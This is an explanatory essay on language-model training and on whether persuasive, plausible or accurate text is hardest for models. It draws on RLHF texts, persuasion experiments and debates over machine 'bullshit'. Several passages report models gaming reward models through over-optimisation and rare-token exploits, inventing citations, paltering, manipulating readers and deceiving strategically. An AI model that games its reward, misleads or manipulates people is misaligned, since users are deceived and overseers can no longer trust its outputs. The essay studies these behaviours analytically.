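# Plausible, persuasive or accurate text: which is hardest for language models, and what their training selects

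## How language models are trained, and where the question comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word at a time, choosing each word based on all the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write code, draft letters and argue a case. The text a model produces may sound competent, change the reader's mind, be true, or do the reader some good, and it can easily do one of these without the others. For example, a well-made leaflet for a useless medicine can sound right and win customers, while an accurate leaflet full of dosage tables may win none.

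Whether plausible, persuasive or accurate text is hardest for a language model depends a good deal on how the model is trained. Engineers choose something they can measure, called the training signal, and have a computer repeatedly adjust the model to improve that measurement. They do not write rules for sounding competent or being right. Training strengthens the abilities that improve the measurement, whether or not anyone wanted them.

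### Predicting the next word

The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (a developer's technical account of a new model) for a model of 2026, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that AI systems wrote. The model works through a passage and at every point gives each possible next word a probability. Strictly speaking it handles tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do here. Training compares the probabilities with the word that actually follows. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the standard loss, the number that training tries to make small:

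loss = −[ log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + … ]

The vertical bar means "given". Each term is zero if the model gave the word that followed a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. If the next word in the document is "Canberra", the loss at that word is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If the writer made the common mistake and put "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and training raises the probability the model gives "Sydney" next time. Over many documents, a model achieves the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten writers put "Canberra" and one puts "Sydney", the best possible prediction is 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney", because the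 loss counts each writer equally, whether right or wrong.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does little else. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and most later work followed its three-step training recipe.

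The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on these examples with the same loss as before, but calculated only on the words of the answer. OpenAI's team used about 13,000 prompts and hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write demonstrations and judge outputs. Later projects use more examples and less human writing. Tülu 3, for instance, used about a million examples, most of them synthetic. The model is still trained to match existing text, but now somebody has chosen that text as worth imitating. The model learns to copy a demonstration's errors along with its tone and layout.

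### Learning from human comparisons

Imitation teaches a model what one good answer looks like, but nothing about why another answer is worse. Judging replies is also quicker than writing them. So in the second step, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking four replies yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the dataset's roughly 33,000 prompts produced many comparisons.

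From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. A simple formula links scores to human choices. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities fit the choices that labellers made. *RENEW* (2026), which applies the formula to simulated environments, credits it to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and credits the idea of learning rewards from human comparisons to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

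Predictions of which reply a labeller will prefer depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score changes none of them. A high score therefore means that a labeller would probably prefer that reply to the alternatives. If all the replies being compared contain the same false claim, the comparison provides no information about that claim.

In OpenAI's project, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy, which is respectable given how often the labellers disagreed. But the labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. When their criteria clashed,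 they prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

The third step is reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things out and does more of whatever earns a reward. The language model receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The three steps together go by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity to maximise is

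average score of the replies − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance between the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the same words. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the new model closer to the starting model, which leaves less room to raise the score.

Training needs this brake because the score only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning readily exploits the differences. If the score is optimised too hard, it keeps rising while the quality of the replies peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include long, confident replies that score well without being more helpful, and replies that repeat rare tokens the reward model overrates.

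The method worked well within its limits. Labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the reply should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Accuracy on these tasks rose along with approval, although nothing in the formula required it to.

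### Choosing among drafts and checking answers

Developers can use a reward model with fewer resources by leaving the language model unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n replies to the same prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked reply. Lambert notes that companies use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-ranked replies, typically after generating 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

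Suppose that one reply in twenty has a feature that the scorer rewards above everything else. The best of 16 sampled replies will have that feature 56% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 16 has it. With 32 replies, the figure rises to 81%. The feature might be an unusually clear explanation or an air of authority. Selection amplifies whichever one the scorer rewards, but only if the model already produces it occasionally.

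For some questions, code can score a model's replies, so no human has to judge which is better. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can extract the final number from its reply and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the check may be a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. For example, a Fibonacci function should return 55 for the tenth number. Developers call such signals verifiable rewards.

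In each round of training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. This repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems. Many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because the algorithm learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. According to Lambert, the gains carry over to problems outside the training set and to some other domains. However, the checks that decide which attempts succeed are narrow. Code that compares a final number with 77 doesn't check the reasoning that led to it, and unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

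Developers now combine all of these methods. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that did much to popularise verifiable rewards, was trained on them at length. Its developers then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with a run that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. That share has grown since. Some developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then use their outputs to teach a single final one. Combining methods makes it hard to tell from a finished model which training signal produced which habit, so experiments that change one stage at a time are better evidence than impressions of the product.

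The next-word loss, used in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, measures likeness to existing text. A reward model's score is a forecast of human approval. A verifiable reward measures whether an answer passed a check. None of these signals measures truth in general. The verifiable reward comes closest, but only where somebody can write the check. For a request such as explaining opportunity cost in economics, one of Lambert's examples, a judge has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness together, so the reward again measures approval.

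### Where the question comes from

The idea that AI might become persuasive before it gains other abilities is older than today's chatbots. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if machines became powerful persuaders before anyone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad competence across unrelated tasks. The essay appeared in November 2020, the year OpenAI presented GPT-3.

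Besides chatbots, the essay covers software that tests and targets political messages, the algorithms behind news feeds and search results, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise a human what to say next. It also covers drugs that make people suggestible and specially built inputs that might make an AI system change sides. The essay's main reason for claiming that persuasion does not require AGI is that most of these tools already existed in some weak form and could keep improving.

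Progress in language modelling also directly improves systems' ability to persuade. Cheap text analysis makes it possible to measure something as subtle as a user's ideology, and so to train a system to shift it. A tool that learns from millions of conversations gets faster and cleaner feedback than any propagandist of the past. The essay describes a hypothetical system that can identify, for people of a given background, which sequence of challenge, sympathy and change of subject raises the chance of a later change of mind from 10% to 50%.

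Kokotajlo made up those percentages for illustration and labelled the whole essay as speculation. He forecast that persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that societies would become somewhat worse at working out what is true, without a collapse in that ability. The argument is weakest in its step from weak tools to strong ones. A feed or an advertisement can nudge people without having general intelligence, but this does not establish that a machine without it could persuade a well-informed opponent.

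A year later Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that persuasion is unusually easy to train for. Neither essay had much data to draw on. The matter became testable from 2024, when large experiments began to measure how far text from language models moves people's opinions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion by AI systems, cites Barnes's essay alongside several experimental studies. It cautions that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix rational argument with manipulation, and that the line between the two is often blurred, as when a text presents true facts chosen to suit its case. A measured change of opinion does not by itself show whether argument or manipulation produced it.

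Next-word prediction gives a model extensive practice at producing plausible text that resembles competent writing, but it is unclear how much more it takes to persuade a reader who starts out with a different view. It is also unclear whether persuading is easier than being accurate or helpful. If it is, models will tend to become convincing before they become reliable, and training on human approval may widen the gap. If it is not, there is much less reason to worry about models becoming persuasive first.

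## What the words mean: plausible, persuasive, accurate, helpful and "harder"

It helps to define success at each of these tasks before ranking them by difficulty. A text's accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it, but its plausibility, persuasiveness and helpfulness do. An article on heart surgery may seem expert to a novelist and flawed to a surgeon. Whether it persuades depends on what its readers already believed, and whether it helps depends on what they wanted.

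### Four properties of a text

A text is plausible if a reader takes it, at first sight, for what a competent and informed writer would have written. Fluency alone is not enough. In an example from *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI systems, GPT-3 was asked why we should protect the moon's environment and wrote that the moon is "home to many unique plants and animals". The sentence is fluent, but anyone who knows that the moon is barren will see that it is false. A false sentence about the breeding season of an obscure beetle would seem plausible to nearly everybody. Researchers use the word hallucination for output that is false but seems plausible, so whether a false statement counts as one depends partly on who is reading.

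A text is persuasive if it moves a given reader's belief, attitude or action towards the position it argues for. These can change separately. For example, someone may tell a pollster that cycling to work is sensible but keep driving. *Artificial Influence* borrows a distinction Hovland and colleagues drew in 1953 between an opinion, which is a person's usual answer to a specific question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something.

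Text can be persuasive even if nobody intended it to change the reader's mind. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language, and Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient. *Artificial Influence* counts this as persuasion, although Google did not intend it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* defines persuasion as working through a person's thinking or decision-making, in a way that the person could in principle resist. Threats do not count under this definition, so a blackmailer's letter may change what its reader does without being persuasive.

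Accuracy is the share of a text's checkable claims that are true, with every claim counted equally. A page of medical advice with nineteen correct statements and one that recommends a lethal dose is therefore 95% accurate. A condolence letter may contain nothing to check, in which case it has no score. Whether a claim is true does not depend on the reader, but the people who check it can be wrong, and experts have changed their verdict on many claims.

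Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the user's real aims, judged by the outcome, not by how pleased the user is when reading it. A person who asks how much bleach will get red wine out of a wool carpet wants to save the carpet. Bleach damages wool, so a helpful answer advises against using it.

### Cases that pull them apart

Good writing often has all four properties, which makes them easy to confuse, but an invented citation has only some of them. In the talk *Output first*, Wyatt describes asking ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, a topic in philosophy. The list looks right, but a search shows that none of the articles exists. A reference can look right if it has believable surnames and a journal that covers the subject, even when there is no such article.

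Suppose an unknown amateur solves an old problem in mathematics and writes up a correct proof in home-made notation. Journal editors get a manuscript like this most weeks, and nearly all of them are wrong, so they put this one aside. The proof is accurate, but it looks like the work of a crank and convinces nobody, and it will be of no use until somebody translates it into standard notation.

Anyone who calls a text persuasive needs to specify the audience and the outcome. A party leader's excellent speech to the party's own conference may change no minds about policy, because the audience already agreed. The same speech might still convince members who had planned to stay at home to go canvassing.

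True statements can mislead as well. An advertisement reports that an investment fund gained 20% in three of the past six years but omits that it lost 20% in each of the other three. An investment of £1,000 held for all six years would have shrunk to about £885. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of indifference to truth in language models, calls this paltering and defines it as making true but misleading statements. The advertisement is 100% accurate, because accuracy is measured only on the claims a text makes.

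Finally, a user who wants a slim laptop asks a chatbot whether it is good for editing video. The reply fairly praises the screen and the low weight, and the user rates the reply five stars. Two weeks later, the user finds that the laptop can't handle the files. The rating recorded how the user felt before learning this. The reply also did little to persuade the user, who already wanted the laptop.

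| Case | Plausible? | Persuasive? | Accurate? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Yes | Yes: the reader believes the article exists | No | No |
| Correct proof in home-made notation | No | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Speech to supporters | Yes | Not on policy, perhaps on canvassing | Either | Either |
| True facts chosen to mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pleasing advice before a bad purchase | Yes | Barely | Yes, as far as it goes | No |

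Plausibility often helps persuasion, but a text can also persuade without being plausible. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* cites psychological research suggesting that mere exposure to an argument can make it more believable, because it becomes familiar. A crude slogan that no informed person would have written may therefore become more convincing to people who see it often enough.

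### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The fund's advertisement and a sound lecture on pensions can both change what a saver does with £1,000, but most people would object only to the advertisement.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* separates them with nested definitions. Influence, the broadest term, covers anything that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through the person's own thinking. It is called rational persuasion if it openly uses reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation if it covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. By this definition, the advertisement can deceive savers even if every statement in it is true.

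The paper takes its distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation from Susser and colleagues (2019), who base it on autonomy. People persuaded by rational argument understand why their belief changed and endorse the new one, while people who were manipulated feel "played" when they find out, or can't explain their decision when they look back on it. Some writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind.

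It is disputed whether the line between them is clean, largely because facts can be used selectively. Every argument leaves something out, and a barrister who presents only one side is doing the job properly. The paper leaves open how far the distinction will hold up, which may be an empirical question.

The appeal to autonomy does suggest a rough test, which is to tell readers how the writer chose the material and see whether they keep their new belief. Savers who learn about the three missing years will probably abandon the fund. A reader whose views on climate change shift after a clear explanation of the greenhouse effect has no reason to shift back on learning that the writer included it because few people understand how it works. A charity appeal is harder to classify if the writer chose to describe one hungry child because donors respond more to a face than to statistics. On learning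 this, some donors would give anyway, while others would feel used. The test can't sort texts into two groups, because it gives different results for different readers of the same text.

Defining deception by intent is also a problem, because it is unclear whether a language model has any. The paper's definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a model that produces falsehoods by accident. The paper uses the term "strategic deception" for the more worrying case, where a system gives true output under some instructions or rewards and false output under others. Researchers can test for this by changing the incentive and checking whether the falsehoods appear or disappear, without deciding whether the system has a mind.

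### Moving people and seeming convincing

Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people say a text is, while actual persuasiveness is how far it changes their minds. Asking people for their impression is quicker, but it measures only perceived persuasiveness.

For example, suppose two people rate their support for a new bridge from 0 to 100 before and after reading an article in favour of it. The first person goes from 90 to 91 and rates the article nine out of ten for persuasiveness. The second goes from 30 to 38 and rates it four out of ten. The first person's rating is more than twice as high, but the article moved the second person eight times as far. People tend to rate an argument highly when they already agree with it, which is also when their support can increase the least.

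Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured directly how much people's positions changed. They recorded the positions of 835 people in the United States on ten divisive questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, before and after they read a text on each. Some participants read texts from one of four language models, and a control group read neutral text. The control group matters because people's answers can change even when they haven't read an argument. If readers of neutral text move by two points and readers of an argument move by five, only three points are due to the argument. The team also found that the differences between the groups depended on participants' starting attitudes, so a single average may not show that a text persuades doubters but has no effect on supporters.

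One factor that *Artificial Influence* takes from Hovland and colleagues is how long the effect lasts, since a person may seem persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour. A survey straight after reading measures actual persuasion at that moment. To find out whether it lasted, researchers have to survey people again weeks later, which costs more and loses participants.

### Plato and Aristotle on convincing the ignorant

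The idea that persuading people and knowing things might be separate skills is nearly 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated in 1925), Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, what he teaches. Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept treatment after their doctors had failed to.

Socrates first gets Gorgias to agree that teachers persuade too. A pupil who learns arithmetic comes away both convinced and knowing something. A speaker in a law court has too little time to teach a large group anything difficult, so he produces belief without knowledge. Gorgias then claims that an orator will be more convincing than a doctor even about health. When Socrates questions him, he admits that this is true only in front of a crowd that knows no medicine. Socrates concludes that an orator doesn't need the truth, only a way to convince people who don't know the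 subject that he knows it better than the experts.

Plato's orator wins only because the audience lacks knowledge, and would lose the advantage if the audience gained it. Anyone who relies on Plato to argue about persuasion by machines therefore has to show that the audience can't tell the difference and has no way of checking.

Later in the dialogue, a cook and a doctor compete before boys acting as judges to show which of them understands wholesome food. Plato has Socrates predict that "the doctor would starve to death". Cookery offers momentary pleasure, while medicine aims at what is best for the body. This is close to the laptop case. When the benefit or harm of a chatbot's reply comes later, people who rate it right after reading it are in much the same position as the boys.

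Aristotle was more optimistic than Plato. In his treatise on rhetoric, he argues that what is true and better is generally easier to prove and more likely to persuade. He thinks people have a natural capacity for truth and mostly reach it, and when the wrong side wins, he blames those who argued badly for the right one. The two philosophers disagree less than it seems, because Plato compares a skilled speaker with an expert who can't speak well, while Aristotle compares two sides that argue equally well. Experiments on the subject try to reproduce Aristotle's comparison.

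Aristotle also admits that some audiences can't follow even an exact scientific demonstration, so a speaker has to start from what they already accept. He defines rhetoric as finding the available means of persuasion in each case, whether or not they succeed, and compares it to medicine, where a doctor can properly treat a patient who will never recover. On this view, a model that fails to persuade a committed opponent might still have argued as well as anyone could.

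### Frankfurt and the dispute over chatbots

Plato's orator wants to win, while the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005, first published in 1986) has less interest in the audience. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) quotes the essay's central idea, that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it.

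Fisher (2024), in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, sets out Frankfurt's account as four conditions. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, don't care what the audience believes about it, intend to hide that they are bullshitting, and are doing something incompatible with lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The politician doesn't know or care whether this is true, and doesn't care whether anyone is convinced, as long as the remark sounds sincere. By these conditions, bullshit is closer to plausible text than to persuasive text, because the politician needs to sound right but doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

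In 2024 Hicks and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in roughly this sense, and that calling its errors "hallucinations" misdescribes them, since the program doesn't perceive anything. They distinguished hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. ChatGPT, they argued, produces at least the soft kind whether or not it has intentions, because without intentions it can't intend to convey truths, and if it does have them, its design suggests that they concern sounding human. On this account even a true answer can be bullshit, since a speaker who is indifferent to truth can be right by luck.

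Fisher objects that indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless program can't have. A program without intentions may also not count as a speaker, just as wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore restates the charge without mental terms. On this version, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a statement that hasn't been assessed for truth. Models can do this, but with suitable safeguards they don't have to. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond in front of laughing onlookers. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. The change suggests that safeguards can help, but it is weak evidence because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next and this is only one pair.

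Others want to judge the output without considering the speaker. Wyatt reports three arguments for this from Gunkel and Coghlan (2025). First, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track truth, so it is wrong to call them totally indifferent to it. Second, comparing a program to a careless human assumes that the program can care, which it may not be able to do. Third, if everything a model writes is bullshit, the word doesn't distinguish five invented articles from a referee's report that finds real flaws in a draft. Wyatt proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition makes "bullshit" mean nearly the same as "unhelpful", so it is easier to apply but leaves out much of what Frankfurt was describing.

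Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, thinks the label "bullshit" doesn't fit ChatGPT because it has no motive. Frankfurt's bullshitter neglects the truth in pursuit of something else. Indifference to truth isn't enough, since an actor rehearsing a part doesn't care whether the lines are true and isn't bullshitting. Routledge compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps a walker find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Next-word prediction misleads where most writers make the same mistake, just as a compass misleads where magnetic and geographic north diverge.

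*The Polite Liar* (2025) places the indifference to truth in a model's training rather than in the model itself. It argues that training on human preferences rewards fluency, tone and apparent helpfulness, none of which encodes truth, so truth has no influence on the result. This avoids the puzzle about machine minds, but the claim that truth has no influence is too strong. Labellers mark down the errors they notice, and after training on their choices InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. Truth does have some influence, which is weakest where labellers can't see the mistake. Researchers can measure how strong it is in practice, as *Machine Bullshit* attempts to do with an index of indifference to truth. For comparing kinds of training, that measurement is more useful than knowing whether Frankfurt's term "bullshit" applies.

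### Four meanings of "harder"

The claim that one kind of text is harder for a language model than another can mean at least four different things.

"Harder" may mean that the training signal takes more work to obtain. Pretraining needs no judge, because the next word is already in the document. To measure persuasion properly, someone has to find people and ask for their views twice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* lists easier substitutes, including click-through rates and whether people express agreement during a conversation. A program can check the accuracy of a sum in a fraction of a second, but a claim about the long-term effects of a diet may take decades to settle. Helpfulness is often difficult to measure too, because the outcome comes late and other things affect it.

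It may mean that the model needs more optimisation, which is to say more training or selection from a given starting point. Best-of-n selection offers a simple way to count this. If a fraction p of a model's replies succeed, the number of replies needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

As an invented example, suppose that half of a model's replies sound competent and one in a hundred would change a certain sceptic's mind. It takes 4 replies to have at least a 90% chance of getting one that sounds competent, and 230 to have the same chance of getting one that would persuade the sceptic. The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a success on sight.

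"Harder" may also mean that a task requires more knowledge or reasoning from any writer, human or machine. Inventing a reference requires knowing how references look, while supplying a real one requires knowing the literature or having access to a library. Plato's orator needed less knowledge than the doctor. The amount required also depends on the audience, since a speech that persuades a crowd may not persuade a panel of specialists.

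"Harder" may instead mean that models lag further behind skilled people. That gap reflects human strengths as much as the task itself. For example, dividing twenty-digit numbers by hand is hard for an accountant but easy for a calculator. With persuasion, a small gap could mean that models argue very well, or that even professional campaigners rarely change anyone's political views by much.

Writers on the subject often switch between meanings of "harder". Barnes's argument that persuasion is unusually easy to train for is largely about the training signal, while Kokotajlo's claim that persuasion tools don't require general intelligence is about knowledge and reasoning. One of these claims could be right even if the other is wrong.

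Which of two tasks is harder can easily depend on which of these meanings we use. Suppose one model has to prove a difficult theorem in a form that a proof checker accepts, and another has to write a leaflet that raises support for a local bridge by one point on a 100-point scale. The proof may take hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones, while the leaflet needs a few local facts and some tact. The proof is much harder in terms of the knowledge and reasoning it requires.

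The order is reversed for the training signal, which is easier to get for the proof than for the leaflet. The checker can accept or reject an attempted proof within minutes, at almost no cost. For the leaflet, suppose that readers' changes of view have a standard deviation of 10 points, meaning they typically differ from the average by about that much. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect then requires about 1,570 people to read the leaflet and as many again to read something neutral. That is more than 3,100 people to judge a single draft, and training may involve thousands of drafts.

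A developer could save nearly all of this money by having another language model judge the leaflets. Khan and colleagues (2024), cited in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, found that models' judgements of persuasiveness were fairly well correlated with people's. But such a judge estimates how convincing the leaflet seems. The developer would still need the 3,100 readers to find out whether it has changed anyone's mind about the bridge.

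## Whether persuading is harder than sounding plausible

Competent people write most advertisements and newspaper columns, and most readers think the same afterwards as they did before. This is the everyday reason for believing that persuading is harder than sounding plausible, and it fits into a short argument:

1. A text is plausible if it resembles what a competent and informed writer would have written.
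2. A text is persuasive only if it moves a reader, who may resist.
3. Most competent writing changes few minds.
4. So resembling competent writing is not enough, and persuading requires something more.

It follows that persuading takes more than sounding plausible, but not how much more. The extra requirement could be hard to meet, such as a deep understanding of the reader, or easy, such as little more than an instruction to argue for one side.

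The premise that most competent writing changes few minds is also weaker evidence than it looks. Recipes, obituaries and bus timetables aren't meant to change minds, and newspaper columns mostly reach readers who already agree. A fairer test would show people arguments they did not choose to read.

### Why readers might resist

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect people to resist persuasion. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them. If some form of words could reliably get strangers to hand over their food, people who knew the words would use them, and listeners who happened to be immune would eat better and leave more children. After many generations the trick would fail on most people. We should therefore expect few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what people do in important matters through a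 short conversation. Barnes adds that deliberate attempts to develop extreme methods, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success, though MKUltra doesn't seem to have been careful research.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes a similar view in the book *Not Born Yesterday*. Someone who believed nothing would be safe from liars but would learn nothing from honest people, so Mercier thinks people evolved to be selective about what they believe. In his account, they reject a message that conflicts with their beliefs unless they think its source is competent and well-meaning or find its arguments good. He says this is why propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups.

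A review of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on the website Traditions of Conflict accepts that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work. Defences that evolved in small groups may also work poorly against modern propaganda.

Barnes's figures on political persuasion fit Mercier's view. Canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any. Propaganda and misinformation in the media shifted vote shares by one or two percentage points in the cases Barnes looked at, though people often saw only a few minutes of it a week. Between 2011 and 2017, about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat.

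These figures mostly reflect brief contact with strangers, and Barnes expects a charismatic and opinionated spouse to have much more influence. They also don't show that persuasion takes rare skill. According to Mercier, good arguments are among the things that overcome people's resistance. A model that can write a sound argument may therefore already have most of what it needs to persuade people, and any remaining resistance might limit a brilliant writer about as much as a competent one.

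The evolutionary argument applies best to beliefs that people act on. A mistaken opinion about public pensions does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so natural selection would have done little to make such opinions hard to change. Barnes similarly suspects that beliefs are easier to change, and matter less, when people profess them mainly to show which group they belong to.

### Single messages from 24 models

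In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the fairer test with 25,982 adults in the United States. They fine-tuned 22 open models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 general examples of instructions and answers. They added two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages.

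The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one message by a model, one by a human, or nothing. Everyone then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. A message's effect is the average support among its readers minus the average among people who read nothing.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. The link with size was roughly

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ average size)

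where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of parameters therefore adds about 0.87 points, whether that means going from one billion to two or from 100 billion to 200 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was about as persuasive as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. No model did significantly better than the human messages. A different curve, which fitted the data somewhat better, flattens even sooner. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion.

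To find out why larger models did better, the researchers measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading level, and use of moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was, but a score out of three did. Messages earned one point each for mostly correct spelling and grammar, staying on topic, and arguing on the right side. The researchers estimated that models averaging two or less persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. When they adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

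Any plausible argument for the policy would pass all three checks. The checks are less demanding than plausibility, since a message about veterans' healthcare could pass them with absurd statistics. If passing them explains most of the gain in persuasiveness from larger models, then a model that can write a plausible argument can already persuade about as well as any other, at least in one short message. Small models fall behind because they sometimes ramble or argue for the wrong side, not because they lack persuasive skill.

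That explanation is tentative. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the score may correlate with some other ability they didn't measure. Their preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), said that completing the task appeared to account for the larger models' advantage, but the published version says only that it may. The researchers also chose issues on which earlier research had shown that people can be persuaded, so the same messages might be less persuasive on issues where people hold firmer views.

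The curve may also be flat because 200 words from a stranger can move people only so far. A much more skilled persuader would then do about as well as the others in this experiment. The ten human messages did no better than those from the best models, which fits this explanation, but ten is a small sample.

### What separates one plausible text from another

Differences in effect between equally plausible messages would show that persuasion takes more than plausibility. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effects of messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.42 points after the analysis had allowed for issue, model and size. A message one standard deviation more persuasive than average would move readers by about 9 points instead of 6. The standard deviation for models was 0.98 points, so which message people read mattered more than which model wrote it, although some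 of the spread between messages presumably comes from small models that failed at the task.

In two studies, tailoring messages to the reader did not clearly make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader, but its tailored messages did no better overall than untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Generic messages do work, even on divisive subjects. In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that such messages shifted attitudes on policies including an assault weapons ban.

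*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) looks for the difference between plausible and persuasive text in tweets by companies and other organisations. It uses 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, most of them posted by the same account within 45 days, in which one tweet drew many more likes. For example, a shoe company might announce the same trainers twice in different words and get far more likes the second time. If both announcements sound competent, something else must explain the extra likes.

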